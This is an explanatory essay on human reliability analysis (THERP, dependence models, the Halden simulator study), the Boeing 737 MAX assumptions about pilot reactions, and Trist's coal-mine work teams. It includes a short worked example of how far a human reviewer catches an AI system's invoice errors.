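Human reliability analysis is perhaps the clearest case in human factors of treating people as system components. Its main product is the human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a given task. Engineers enter these probabilities in a risk calculation beside the failure rates of pumps and valves.

### Two valves and one operator

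A nuclear plant's risk calculation starts with something going wrong, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows the events that could come next. Engineers estimate the probability of success or failure at each step and multiply the probabilities along each path. At some steps, the plant is safe only if a person does the right thing.

The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes a reactor where operators dealing with a broken cooling pipe had to open two valves so that the pumps could draw water from a sump. Suppose that either valve is enough and that each has a 0.001 chance of sticking. If they stick independently, the chance that both do is 0.000001. But the operators normally reached for both switches at once, so anyone who forgot one would almost certainly forget the other. The handbook's basic figure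 for forgetting a step is 0.003. On these numbers, an operator is 3,000 times as likely to forget both valves as both valves are to stick.

The best argument for giving operators an error probability is that leaving them out of the calculation in effect assumes they never make mistakes, which makes the second valve look far more useful than it is.

Swain and Guttmann were psychologists at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, and had done the human error analysis for a large American study of reactor accidents published in 1975. Their method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), is still one of the most widely used of its kind. The 1980 handbook was a draft for comment, and the final version came out in 1983.

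### From a task to a number

An analyst using THERP first divides a job into steps, such as reopening a valve after a test. For each step, the analyst works out what the person has to notice, decide, remember and do, and which mistakes are likely. The analyst then gives the step a basic error probability, which is the chance of failure if nothing else in the job affected it.

Swain and Guttmann had very little data from nuclear plants, so they extrapolated many of the basic figures from laboratory experiments and other industries. Where they had nothing to extrapolate from, they used their own judgement, which they called "a regrettable state of affairs". In *Research Information Letter No. 140*, Robert Minogue recommended the final handbook to a colleague at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1984, but pointed out that some of the figures came from weapons development, the space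 programme and oil refining. He warned that using the handbook could lead people to assume more precision than anyone could yet achieve.

The analyst next adjusts the basic error probability for the conditions of the work, which Swain and Guttmann call performance shaping factors. Their list includes lighting, labels, instructions, fatigue and stress. It also includes degrading or meaningless work, threats of job loss, and recognition for good work, so it covers some of what Bannon found missing. They mention a Swedish plant that carpeted its control room to reduce noise. The operators were pleased because they took the carpet as a sign that the company cared about them.

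The calculation omits many of these factors, however, because Swain and Guttmann had no data on their effects and no equation for combining them. In their example, an analyst starts with an error probability of 0.001 and a likely range of 0.0001 to 0.01. The analyst might halve the estimate to 0.0005 for particularly good conditions or double it to 0.002 for particularly bad ones, but the range stays the same. The range covers a factor of 100, so the adjustment is small compared with the uncertainty.

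After allowing for dependence between the steps, the analyst combines their probabilities in a tree that branches into success and failure at each step, including later checks. In another of the handbook's examples, an operator has a 0.01 chance of leaving the main valve for emergency cooling water in the wrong position after a quarterly test, and there is a 0.1 chance that nobody corrects the mistake straight away, so the chance of both is 0.001. Two monthly checks, each with a 0.05 chance of missing the fault, shorten the time the valve stays wrong. With these checks, the chance that the water is unavailable when the plant needs it falls to about 0.0004. Swain and Guttmann thought their figures were good enough for this sort of comparison between two ways of running the same plant.

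### When the checker makes the same mistake

Two tasks are dependent if failure at one changes the chance of failure at the other. For example, a checker who would miss one error in ten when working independently may miss many more after seeing the first person's work.

Swain and Guttmann explain this with a tax return. Someone who checks a sum by adding up the column again in the same direction will probably repeat any mistake. Adding in the other direction is better, but a badly written 3 that looked like an 8 the first time may look like an 8 again. Waiting a day makes the second addition practically independent of the first, but it doesn't help much with an ambiguous instruction, because the person will probably misread it the same way again.

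Let $N$ be the chance that the second person fails when working independently, and let $a$ be the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The chance that the second person fails if the first has failed is then

$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}) = a + (1-a)N.$$

THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own value of $a$. The table shows what happens when an operator makes an error with probability 0.01 and a checker working independently would miss it with probability 0.1.

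| Dependence | $a$ | Formula for the checker | Checker misses the error | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | $N$ | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Low | 1/20 | $(1+19N)/20$ | 0.145 | 0.0015 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | $(1+6N)/7$ | 0.229 | 0.0023 |
| High | 1/2 | $(1+N)/2$ | 0.55 | 0.0055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

An independent checker catches nine errors in ten. At high dependence the checker catches fewer than half, and at complete dependence the checker catches none of them.

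Replacing the checker with a better one may not help much. Suppose the new checker would miss only one error in a hundred when working independently. The chance that both people fail would drop from 0.001 to 0.0001 with zero dependence, but only from 0.0055 to about 0.0051 with high dependence. Keeping the original checker and reducing the dependence from high to moderate would help much more, lowering the chance to 0.0023.

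These results depend heavily on the values of $a$. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the values have no documented technical basis, although analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The only reason the 1980 draft gives for choosing them is that they lead to "believable answers". Swain and Guttmann had earlier tried values of about a quarter, a half and three quarters, but dropped them because low dependence then gave results too far from independence.

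Yang and Park tried to estimate $a$ from experiments in which student operators raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 per cent. The reactor was in fully automatic mode, but the students still had to follow a procedure and made mistakes in doing so. For eight pairs of actions, Yang and Park counted how often a student who failed at the first also failed at the second. Their estimates of $a$ ran from 20 to 100 per cent, all above THERP's moderate level.

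That would mean analysts have been too optimistic for forty years, but the evidence is weak. Each pair of actions had between 12 and 16 trials, and students failed at both actions in only one or two of them. The list includes only pairs with at least one such joint failure, so it probably overstates dependence. Yang and Park also assumed a basic error probability of 0.1 per cent, although the students failed at the first action of a pair in 6 to 33 per cent of trials. If the students' basic error probability for the second action was 10 per cent, the lowest estimate of dependence falls from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. The experiment also tested successive actions by one person, who may repeat a mistake for reasons that don't apply to a separate checker. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary, and so far it is mainly useful as a way of measuring $a$.

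Analysts can also assume too much dependence. In *Lessons Learned from Dependency Usage in HERA*, Whaley, Boring and colleagues (2007) found that analysts commonly calculate a level of dependence without first asking whether there is any. Whaley and colleagues think dependence comes mostly from mindset. Two actions by the same crew, in the same place and close together in time, can be independent if they belong to unrelated tasks. But a second checker who shares the operator's mindset is not independent, and two crews working years apart can make the same mistake if both have learned to regard a faulty condition as normal.

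### Fourteen crews in a simulator

The obvious way to test human reliability analysis (HRA) is to predict what real crews will do and then watch them. NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes such a test at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen crews of licensed operators each worked through an easier and a harder version of two simulated accidents, a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of the water supply to the steam generators.

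Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods, several of them based on THERP, to predict how the crews would perform on 15 specific actions. The crews did not know the scenarios in advance. The staff who analysed the crews' performance had not seen the predictions, and the group assessing the predictions reviewed them before learning how the crews had done.

In the easier version of the tube rupture, all fourteen crews identified and isolated the damaged generator. In the harder version, some of the radiation readings that would have indicated the rupture had failed, and seven of the fourteen crews did not do so. In the harder water-supply accident, the level readings for two of the three generators were wrong. Some crews watched the readings but were so absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water that they never worked out what the real levels were.

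The methods gave considerably different predictions for the same action, even though all the teams had the same detailed descriptions. Some analyses gave error probabilities that were much too low for the hardest actions. In some cases the analysts had not considered how the crew would diagnose the problem. In others they listed the right difficulties but did not raise the probability accordingly. Many analyses ranked the actions in the wrong order of difficulty, and some gave very easy and very hard actions probabilities that differed by less than a factor of ten. No method's predictions were consistently too high or too low, so a regulator can't choose one method as the cautious option.

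A test with fourteen crews can only check large probabilities. If the true chance of failure is 0.01, there is an 87 per cent chance that none of the crews fails, and if it is 0.001, there is a 99 per cent chance. The Halden experiment could therefore show that an estimate of 0.01 was far too low for an action that half the crews failed, but it couldn't distinguish 0.01 from 0.001 for an easy action. Many of the figures in a plant's risk calculation are at least that small.

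It was also hard to tell whether the methods or the analysts were responsible for the disagreements, because most methods were used by only one team. A second study used a simulator at an American plant to confirm and extend the results. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) explains that several teams applied each method, so the two effects could be separated. The comparison showed which parts of a method analysts are likely to apply differently.

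### Whose error probability is it?

Some critics think this approach looks for the source of error in the wrong place. The engineer Ed Dougherty argued in 1990 that analysts were treating human failure too much like hardware failure, and called for a second generation of methods that accounted for thinking and context. Hollnagel went further, arguing that the conditions people work in predict failure better than any error rate assigned to the person or the action. His method, CREAM, published in 1998, starts with an assessment of how much control people have over their situation. Cooper, Ramey-Smith and colleagues had already developed another method, ATHEANA, for the NRC. Analysts use it to find the combinations of plant conditions and pressures most likely to lead a crew to make mistakes.

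The Halden results support the critics on the main point. The same crews had to identify the damaged generator in both tube ruptures. None failed in one, but seven failed in the other because some of the readings were missing. A table that gave this task a single error probability could not have predicted both results.

But seven out of fourteen is itself a failure rate. The objection counts against assigning a probability of error to a person, or to an action taken out of its setting. It doesn't rule out assigning one to trained crews in a well-described situation. Practitioners can also reply that performance shaping factors were always meant to represent the context. Swain and Guttmann wrote that an analyst can treat a person "much as" any other component, but they rejected the conclusion that people function like other components, because human performance varies much more. They expected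 the estimates to be rough but usually adequate.

This reply seems right about why plants need the numbers, but it seems to overstate how well analysts can produce them. At Halden, some analysts described the context correctly and still got the number wrong. Crews also took different routes through the same procedures, and most of the methods have no explicit way to account for this variation.

The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS (Integrated Human Event Analysis System), is partly an attempt to make analysts agree more. It starts from a description of the event and its context, and divides what people have to do into detecting, understanding, deciding, acting and coordinating between teams. It also treats running out of time as a separate kind of failure. If $P_t$ is the chance that people need more time than they have, and $P_c$ is the chance that they fail even with enough time, the error probability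 is

$$P = 1 - (1-P_t)(1-P_c).$$

With $P_t = 0.05$ and $P_c = 0.01$, the total probability of error is about 0.06. Training that halved $P_c$ would lower the total only to about 0.055, unless it also made people faster. An earlier alarm might help much more.

THERP is flawed as a way of treating people because boredom and morale affect its results only if they change the error rate. A miserable job that people do accurately would score well. The method also starts from the existing division of work, and an analyst can complete every step without asking whether the operators' job is just the tasks that were not automated. Swain and Guttmann interviewed and observed plant staff to collect information, but the staff had no formal part in deciding what to change.

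The method relies much less on assuming a fixed response, because the analyst must consider that the operator may do the wrong thing. This is more cautious than designing an aircraft around one expected pilot reaction. The method can also protect workers from blame. Swain and Guttmann describe how statisticians in the early 1900s labelled some workers "accident prone" when chance could explain their accidents. Swain and Guttmann advised looking for accident-prone situations instead, and much of their handbook is about confusing labels, badly placed switches and unclear instructions. As with Chapanis and the landing gear lever, a limited description of the person led to better equipment.

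### Counting the reviewer of an AI system

The dependence formulas apply to any safeguard in which a person checks something, including the output of an AI system. Suppose a system that approves invoices gets 1 in 100 wrong. A reviewer who works independently and misses 1 in 10 of those errors would let through 1,000 wrong decisions in a million invoices. But reviewers typically look at the same documents as the system, on the same screen, with the system's answer already showing. If that amounts to high dependence, the reviewer will miss 55 in 100 of the errors, and 5,500 wrong decisions will get through.

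The reviewer and the system can fail together for two reasons. The system's answer may influence the reviewer, or a shared input, such as a forged invoice, may mislead both. Specialists disagree about whether the second case counts as dependence. Whaley and colleagues treat errors that merely share a cause as a separate matter, while Boring, one of those colleagues, argues elsewhere that dependence comes from shared conditions. Swain and Guttmann didn't find the distinction useful in practice, since the analyst needs the same probability either way.

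The distinction matters to someone designing the reviewer's job, though, because the remedies are different. Hiding the system's answer until the reviewer has reached their own prevents it from influencing them, but they will still see the forged invoice. A phone call to the supplier could expose the forgery because it gives the reviewer information the system didn't have.

The reviewer's miss rate can also change when the system improves. Suppose that in 10,000 invoices the system makes 80 obvious errors and 20 plausible ones. The reviewer misses 5 per cent of the obvious errors and 80 per cent of the plausible ones, so 20 of the 100 errors (4 + 16) get through, an overall miss rate of 20 per cent. A new version of the system makes the same 20 plausible errors but none of the obvious ones. It makes a fifth as many errors, but 16 still get through. Anyone who applied the old miss rate of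 20 per cent would have expected only four, which is the substitution assumption again. More than 16 may get through, because the reviewer now sees only one error in every 500 invoices and may pay less attention.

The reviewer's error probability also depends on how much time they have. If half of the errors take longer to find than the time allowed for each invoice, the reviewer will miss about half of them, however careful they are. A company that sets a daily quota therefore partly determines this probability.

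Companies do have one advantage over nuclear plants, which is that a reviewer may handle more cases in a week than a control room crew has accidents in a career. A company can plant known errors among the real cases and compare reviewers who see the system's answer with reviewers who don't. If they miss 10 per cent of the planted errors without the answer and 37 per cent with it, Yang and Park's approach gives

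$$a = \frac{0.37 - 0.10}{1 - 0.10} = 0.30,$$

which is between moderate and high dependence. With a few hundred planted errors, this estimate would be far more reliable than anything Yang and Park could get from 16 trials. But it measures only the influence of the system's answer, because errors that mislead both the system and an unaided reviewer are already part of the 10 per cent. The planted errors also have to be as plausible as the ones the system really makes. If the company plants only obvious ones, both miss rates will look better than they are.

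## The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots' reactions as a design assumption

Nuclear engineers include the chance of human failure in their risk calculations, but aircraft manufacturers had no accepted way of doing so. In 2002, a joint study by the industry and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond correctly and at once. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board.

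### A tail that moved by itself

The MAX was a new version of a 1967 design, with larger engines that Boeing had to mount higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Extra thrust could pitch the nose up further, towards a stall. In one FAA certification manoeuvre, the control column also went slack instead of resisting smoothly, as the rules required. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail.

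The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, examined how Boeing had assessed this software. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the original version worked like this:

1. MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
2. If the angle-of-attack reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. On the accident flights, the first such movement lasted nine or ten seconds.
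3. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. This is called trimming.
4. If the reading was still high five seconds after they stopped trimming, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The pilots could also disable MCAS with two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. After that they had to trim by hand.

Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. The sensors sit outside the fuselage, where birds and ground equipment can hit them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the main account of how this design came about, describes an earlier MCAS that Boeing had built for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and a pilot could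 stop it by pulling back on the stick. Boeing first limited the MAX version to high speeds and 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. In March 2016 it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let MCAS act at low speeds too.

### Three flights with a false reading

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished left sensor to a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight it read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat worked out what was happening and told the crew what to do. The captain eventually cut the power with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and cut the power again. The crew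 trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

The captain recorded several of the alerts in the maintenance log but did not mention the cutout switches. The next morning a different crew flew the aircraft as Lion Air flight 610, and the same problems recurred. The pilots countered the first MCAS inputs and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. They trimmed against it each time but did not fully counter the last few inputs. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

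On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one. The crew only partly countered the first MCAS input. After the second, they discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows that about half a minute before the crash the pilots made two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that they had turned the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS acted again, and the aircraft dived into the ground. All 157 people on board died.

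### How the pilots replaced the second sensor

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. To judge how dangerous this would be, the company had pilots respond to it in an engineering simulator. The testers made the stabiliser move at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would. But they did not simulate the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS on the accident flights, and such a reading also affects other instruments.

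| What the pilots met | Simulator tests | Accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Trim wheel turning, heavier column, nose going down | Yes | Yes |
| Stick shaker | No | Yes |
| Alert that the airspeed readings disagree | No | Yes |
| Alert that the altitude readings disagree | No | Yes |

Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about pilots, based on FAA guidance. It assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement and counter it by using the controls in the normal way, and that this would not take exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve any extra force on the column, for instance by trimming, and that they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. These included the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, in which pilots use the cutout switches and then trim by hand.

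On this basis Boeing classed the hazard as "major", the second lowest of four levels, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure may reduce the pilots' control of the aircraft or add to their workload. That level did not require a second sensor, so the single-sensor design relied on an assumption about how the pilots would react. In effect, the pilots took the place of the second sensor. An engineer would have asked how often a second sensor fails, but the assessment had no figure for how often pilots would fail to react as assumed.

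FAA guidance presumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and complete the procedure within four seconds, and Boeing applied this assumption to MCAS. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, reported that it could find no studies to support the FAA's figures for recognition and reaction times. In the same report, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes, the panel added that pilots in real accidents may take significantly longer.

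Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots' reactions for the flight controls of all its models, and an unfinished FAA review in early 2019 found that it had complied with the regulations. This worried the NTSB because other manufacturers might have certified their aircraft in the same way.

### More than ten seconds

Boeing had some evidence against the four-second figure. In November 2012, an engineer emailed colleagues about a simulator test of a runaway stabiliser during a steep, fast turn. One pilot, with help from the other crew member, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer asked whether they should assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough" and design for a catastrophic failure.

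Boeing recorded the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. They describe four seconds as a typical reaction time and a reaction of more than ten seconds as catastrophic, because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. The House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA, and no rule specifically required it. Michael Teal, the chief engineer of the MAX programme, told the committee's staff that he had approved MCAS without knowing about the slow reaction, the single sensor or the repeated activations.

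The committee's Democratic staff wrote this report, and the Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to be cautious about the report's judgements of motive, but much less so about the emails and test records it quotes. The simulator result came from a handful of pilots, in a manoeuvre that airline passengers never experience, before Boeing made MCAS stronger, so it can't show how many airline pilots would react slowly after take-off. But it was enough to show that it wasn't safe to assume every pilot would react within four seconds.

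A simple calculation shows how much weight the assumption had to bear. Let $r$ be the number of false MCAS activations per flight hour, and $p$ the chance that a crew fails to deal with one. Then

$$\text{crashes per flight hour} = r \times p.$$

Suppose that MCAS activates falsely once in a million flight hours. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours, so no more than one crew in 1,000 can fail to respond correctly. To be 95 per cent confident of that from simulator tests, Boeing would have needed to test about 3,000 crews without a single failure. No manufacturer will run such a test, so it is far more sensible to make false activations rarer with a second sensor, or to limit how far MCAS can move the stabiliser.

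In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his trim. A Boeing engineer replied that this wasn't a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight MCAS "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Participants at a meeting that month also considered a false sensor reading. They concluded that no redesign was necessary because other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also be reacting and MCAS was "small in comparison". They knew that pilots would face several warnings at once, but took this as a reason to worry less about MCAS.

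### What Boeing left out of the manuals

Most MAX pilots first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and some of its employees saw MCAS as a threat to that plan. The minutes of a 2013 meeting include a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. Boeing also dropped a planned cockpit light that would have shown when MCAS had failed to activate. The crashes involved a different fault, but pilots would have learned from the light that MCAS existed.

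On 30 March 2016, a few hours after senior managers approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. He wrote that it operated only far outside normal flying conditions. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not determine whether the technical pilot did.

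Boeing has disputed that it hid anything from the FAA, pointing out that its employees repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and described it as new. The Joint Authorities Technical Review partly agreed, finding that the FAA was not completely unaware of MCAS but had received the information in fragments that went to disconnected groups. Pilots received almost no information about MCAS. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that the company had wanted to give pilots the material they needed to fly the aircraft "rather than try to educate them on the system details".

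The FAA reasoned similarly after the first crash. Its emergency directive of 7 November 2018 told crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. FAA staff had deleted the name MCAS from a draft because the agency wanted crews to recognise a runaway stabiliser rather than spend time troubleshooting MCAS. Three days after the directive, Boeing described the system to airlines, many of which had been asking for more information.

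Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the directive was clearly insufficient. It gave pilots a long list of possible symptoms that did not point to MCAS, required no training, and left them without a good mental model, meaning an understanding of what the system does and why. Bannon's office worker had made much the same complaint about learning to use a computer by rote.

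### Should the crews have recovered?

Some people put much of the blame on the pilots. In April 2019, Muilenburg suggested that they had not "completely" followed the procedures. In September, William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot, argued in the *New York Times Magazine* that the crashes were mainly failures of airmanship.

This view has some merit. The runaway stabiliser procedure existed, and it worked on the flight before the Lion Air crash. The flight 610 crew were in the air for 13 minutes, much longer than four seconds. The Ethiopian crew apparently turned the power back on, which the FAA had told pilots not to do. Hollnagel and Dekker overstate the opposite case when they write that pilots "didn't stand much of a chance". One crew did save the aircraft, partly by trying the switches in both positions to see what happened, which is the sort of improvisation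 Hollnagel and Dekker usually praise.

But that crew had a third pilot who could watch without having to fly. The other crews had to pick out one problem among several, and the symptoms did not match those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed on the Hudson in 2009, told Congress that the shock of a sudden emergency "is real and it is huge" and interferes with quick analysis. Most of the pilots were also experienced. The House committee notes that both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. The Lion Air first officer had more than 4,200, and the Ethiopian first officer had 207.

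Even if a better crew would have recovered, the safety assessment would not be justified, because the design needed nearly every crew to succeed, including tired and inexperienced ones. Only one of the three crews did. Three flights are too few to estimate a failure rate, but two failures in three flights are hard to reconcile with a rate of one in 1,000. The NTSB did not judge the pilots. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in the agency's announcement only that the crews in both accidents had responded differently from what Boeing and the FAA expected.

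### A bad figure or a bad idea of the pilot?

The case supports Bannon's charge less strongly than it seems to, because Boeing's assessment treated pilots less carefully than engineers usually treat components. The assessment simply assumed that pilots would respond correctly after a short delay. Engineers usually ask how often a component fails, how its performance varies and whether the same fault can affect two components at once. If Boeing had asked these questions about pilots, it might well have prevented both crashes.

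A better test would have used ordinary airline pilots who did not know what was coming. It would have started with the false sensor reading, so that the pilots faced all the alerts together, and let MCAS activate repeatedly. The testers would have recorded the slowest reactions as well as the typical one. They would also have seen that the false reading both triggers MCAS and distracts the pilots who are supposed to stop it, which is a form of the dependence that nuclear analysts look for. Such a test requires no interest in the pilots' values or beliefs about their work, so the main fault in the hazard rating was a poor model of the pilot as a component.

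A reaction-time test can show that uninformed pilots react slowly, but it can't give them an understanding of the system or show how that understanding could help them. The Lion Air crew had extended the flaps, and MCAS cannot act with the flaps out. If they had known this, they would have had a good reason to leave the flaps extended. The captain of the earlier flight might also have written a more useful log entry if he had known what he had switched off.

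The component view helps explain why Boeing told pilots so little. A component needs the right input at the right moment, not an explanation. If a pilot only has to recognise a runaway stabiliser and operate two switches, it seems safe to leave the reason for the runaway out of the manual. Commercial pressure gave Boeing a motive to keep the manual short, and seeing pilots as components made the omission look harmless.

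Airline pilots had little chance to object. Boeing consulted its own test pilots, and one of them reported the trouble with trimming. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that pilots who work on certification may not fully understand airline operations. The leader of the American Airlines pilots' union called Boeing's silence about MCAS a "huge error of omission". The information that came after the first crash was not enough to save the Ethiopian crew, though they seem to have known about the cutout switches. They would also have needed practice and, above all, a system that pushed the nose down less forcefully.

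The MAX does badly on the four questions about treating people as components. The assessment described pilots almost entirely by their response and made them responsible for correcting any software errors. It depended on a fixed reaction within a set time, and the airline pilots who would have to react did not know the system existed.

### What regulators changed

The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations in September 2019. It wanted manufacturers of American airliners, including the MAX, to consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots would respond promptly and correctly. It also asked the FAA to work with human factors experts to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and then to make manufacturers use them. Two more recommendations concerned cockpit systems that tell pilots what to do first when several alerts go off together.

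The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors. The new version acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, and never so strongly that the pilots can't overcome it with the column. Pilots also have to train for it in a simulator. These changes address both $r$ and $p$, and reduce the damage if a crew reacts slowly.

A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail. The manuals must describe such a system and how crews should respond when it goes wrong. The law also ordered an expert review of the assumptions about pilots' response times and required the FAA to include airline pilots in evaluating new aircraft.

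Another provision required newly certified airliners to have an alerting system that helps crews decide which problem to deal with first. In December 2022, Congress exempted aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before the law passed, including two more versions of the MAX. In exchange, it required an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings on these aircraft and eventually on the MAXs already in service.

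In 2024 the FAA also tightened its general rule on safety assessments, which now states explicitly that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The rule might not prevent another MCAS with one sensor, because it applies only to failures that the manufacturer has classed as catastrophic. Boeing had classed the MCAS failure as major because it expected the pilots to stop it. A manufacturer that is too optimistic about pilots could still put a failure in the wrong class, so the rule's effectiveness depends on the quality of the evidence about how pilots react.

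## Coal mines and robot lines: letting workers run the whole task

Sociotechnical design starts from the idea that the people closest to a problem should have the knowledge and authority to deal with it. Boeing did nearly the opposite when it gave airline pilots two cutout switches without telling them about the software those switches would stop. Researchers learned the sociotechnical approach from British coal miners, who were working this way before anyone had a theory about it.

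### How machinery divided the miners

Before mechanisation, small groups of miners handled the whole job of getting coal and ran their own affairs. The mechanised "longwall" method put many more men on each stretch of coal. Managers gave each man a single task and left supervisors to coordinate the work. Trist (1981) reports in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* that in 1949 productivity was not keeping pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for the factories, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20 per cent.

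Eric Trist was a founding member of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, which applied ideas from wartime psychiatry to working life. Ken Bamforth, a trainee at the institute and a former miner, went back to his old colliery in Yorkshire and found groups of men in a new seam exchanging jobs and shifts with hardly any supervision. The area general manager had thought of the technical layout, but the men had proposed who would do what. They told Trist they had adapted practices from before mechanisation. Absence was low, accidents were rare and output was high.

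Trist and Bamforth's paper, *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting* (1951), became the founding text of sociotechnical design, although it is mainly about the conventional longwall method. They blamed the lost productivity largely on how that method divided the work. Problems in one task spread to the next, and men who knew and were paid for only one task had neither the skill nor much reason to fix them.

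The regional coal board did not want the paper to mention the new seam and stopped the research there. It said self-managing groups might work on the seam's short coal faces but would not be feasible on longwalls, so publicity would raise expectations that nobody could meet.

### Fourteen pay packets and one

The board was wrong about longwalls. In the Durham coalfield, the institute's researchers found teams of 40 to 50 men managing themselves on longwalls with the standard machinery. *Alternative Work Organizations*, which Trist, Higgin and colleagues revised from two chapters of their 1963 book, compares one of these teams with a conventional team in the same seam at a neighbouring pit.

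Both teams worked through the same cycle every day, in three shifts:

1. Cuttermen cut under the coal with electrical machines. Other men cleared out the cut, drilled the coal and broke it up with explosives.
2. Fillers shovelled the coal onto a conveyor belt and propped up the roof as they went.
3. Pullers moved the conveyor forward, while stonemen extended the tunnels.

The conventional team's 38 men belonged to 14 groups, each with its own task and its own pay. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving coal that the fillers would have to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton and gave little thought to whether their roof supports would get in the pullers' way. About 32 per cent of the time at the face went on work that did not advance the cycle. Trist and colleagues judged that 7 percentage points of this were unavoidable and the other 25 were work one group had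 made for another. Management paid for the extra work, so nobody objected.

The self-managing team had 41 men, who shared their pay equally and rotated between tasks and shifts under their own scheme. The researchers called this composite working. If a shift finished its task early, it went straight on to the next one in the cycle. Work outside the cycle took less than 1 per cent of the men's time.

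| | Conventional | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks each man worked at, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Shifts lost to absence without a reason | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Shifts lost to accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks without losing a cycle | 12 | 65 |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
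| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

The composite team produced 51 per cent more coal per man, but this overstates the advantage of its methods, because it worked thicker coal and its haulage system broke down less. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each face could have produced at full efficiency, which was 5.6 tons for the composite face and 4.5 for the conventional one. Relative to these estimates, the composite team did about 22 per cent better. This adjustment may still be too generous to the conventional team, because some of its haulage trouble came from managers taking men off maintenance to help faces that had fallen behind.

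However, the study compared only one team of each kind. Trist and colleagues accept that the best conventional faces would beat the worst composite ones, and say their comparison can establish the direction of the effect but perhaps not its size.

Relations between the men also differed. On the conventional face, men trusted and helped their own group but were suspicious of the other 13, which were competing for the same budget. Competing too openly would have weakened their solidarity against management. They avoided this by making paid work for each other, mostly without intending to. On the composite face, everyone belonged to the same group, and a man who had a bad stretch of roof one week could expect someone else to take a turn. The researchers think this relief explains much of why absence was lower there.

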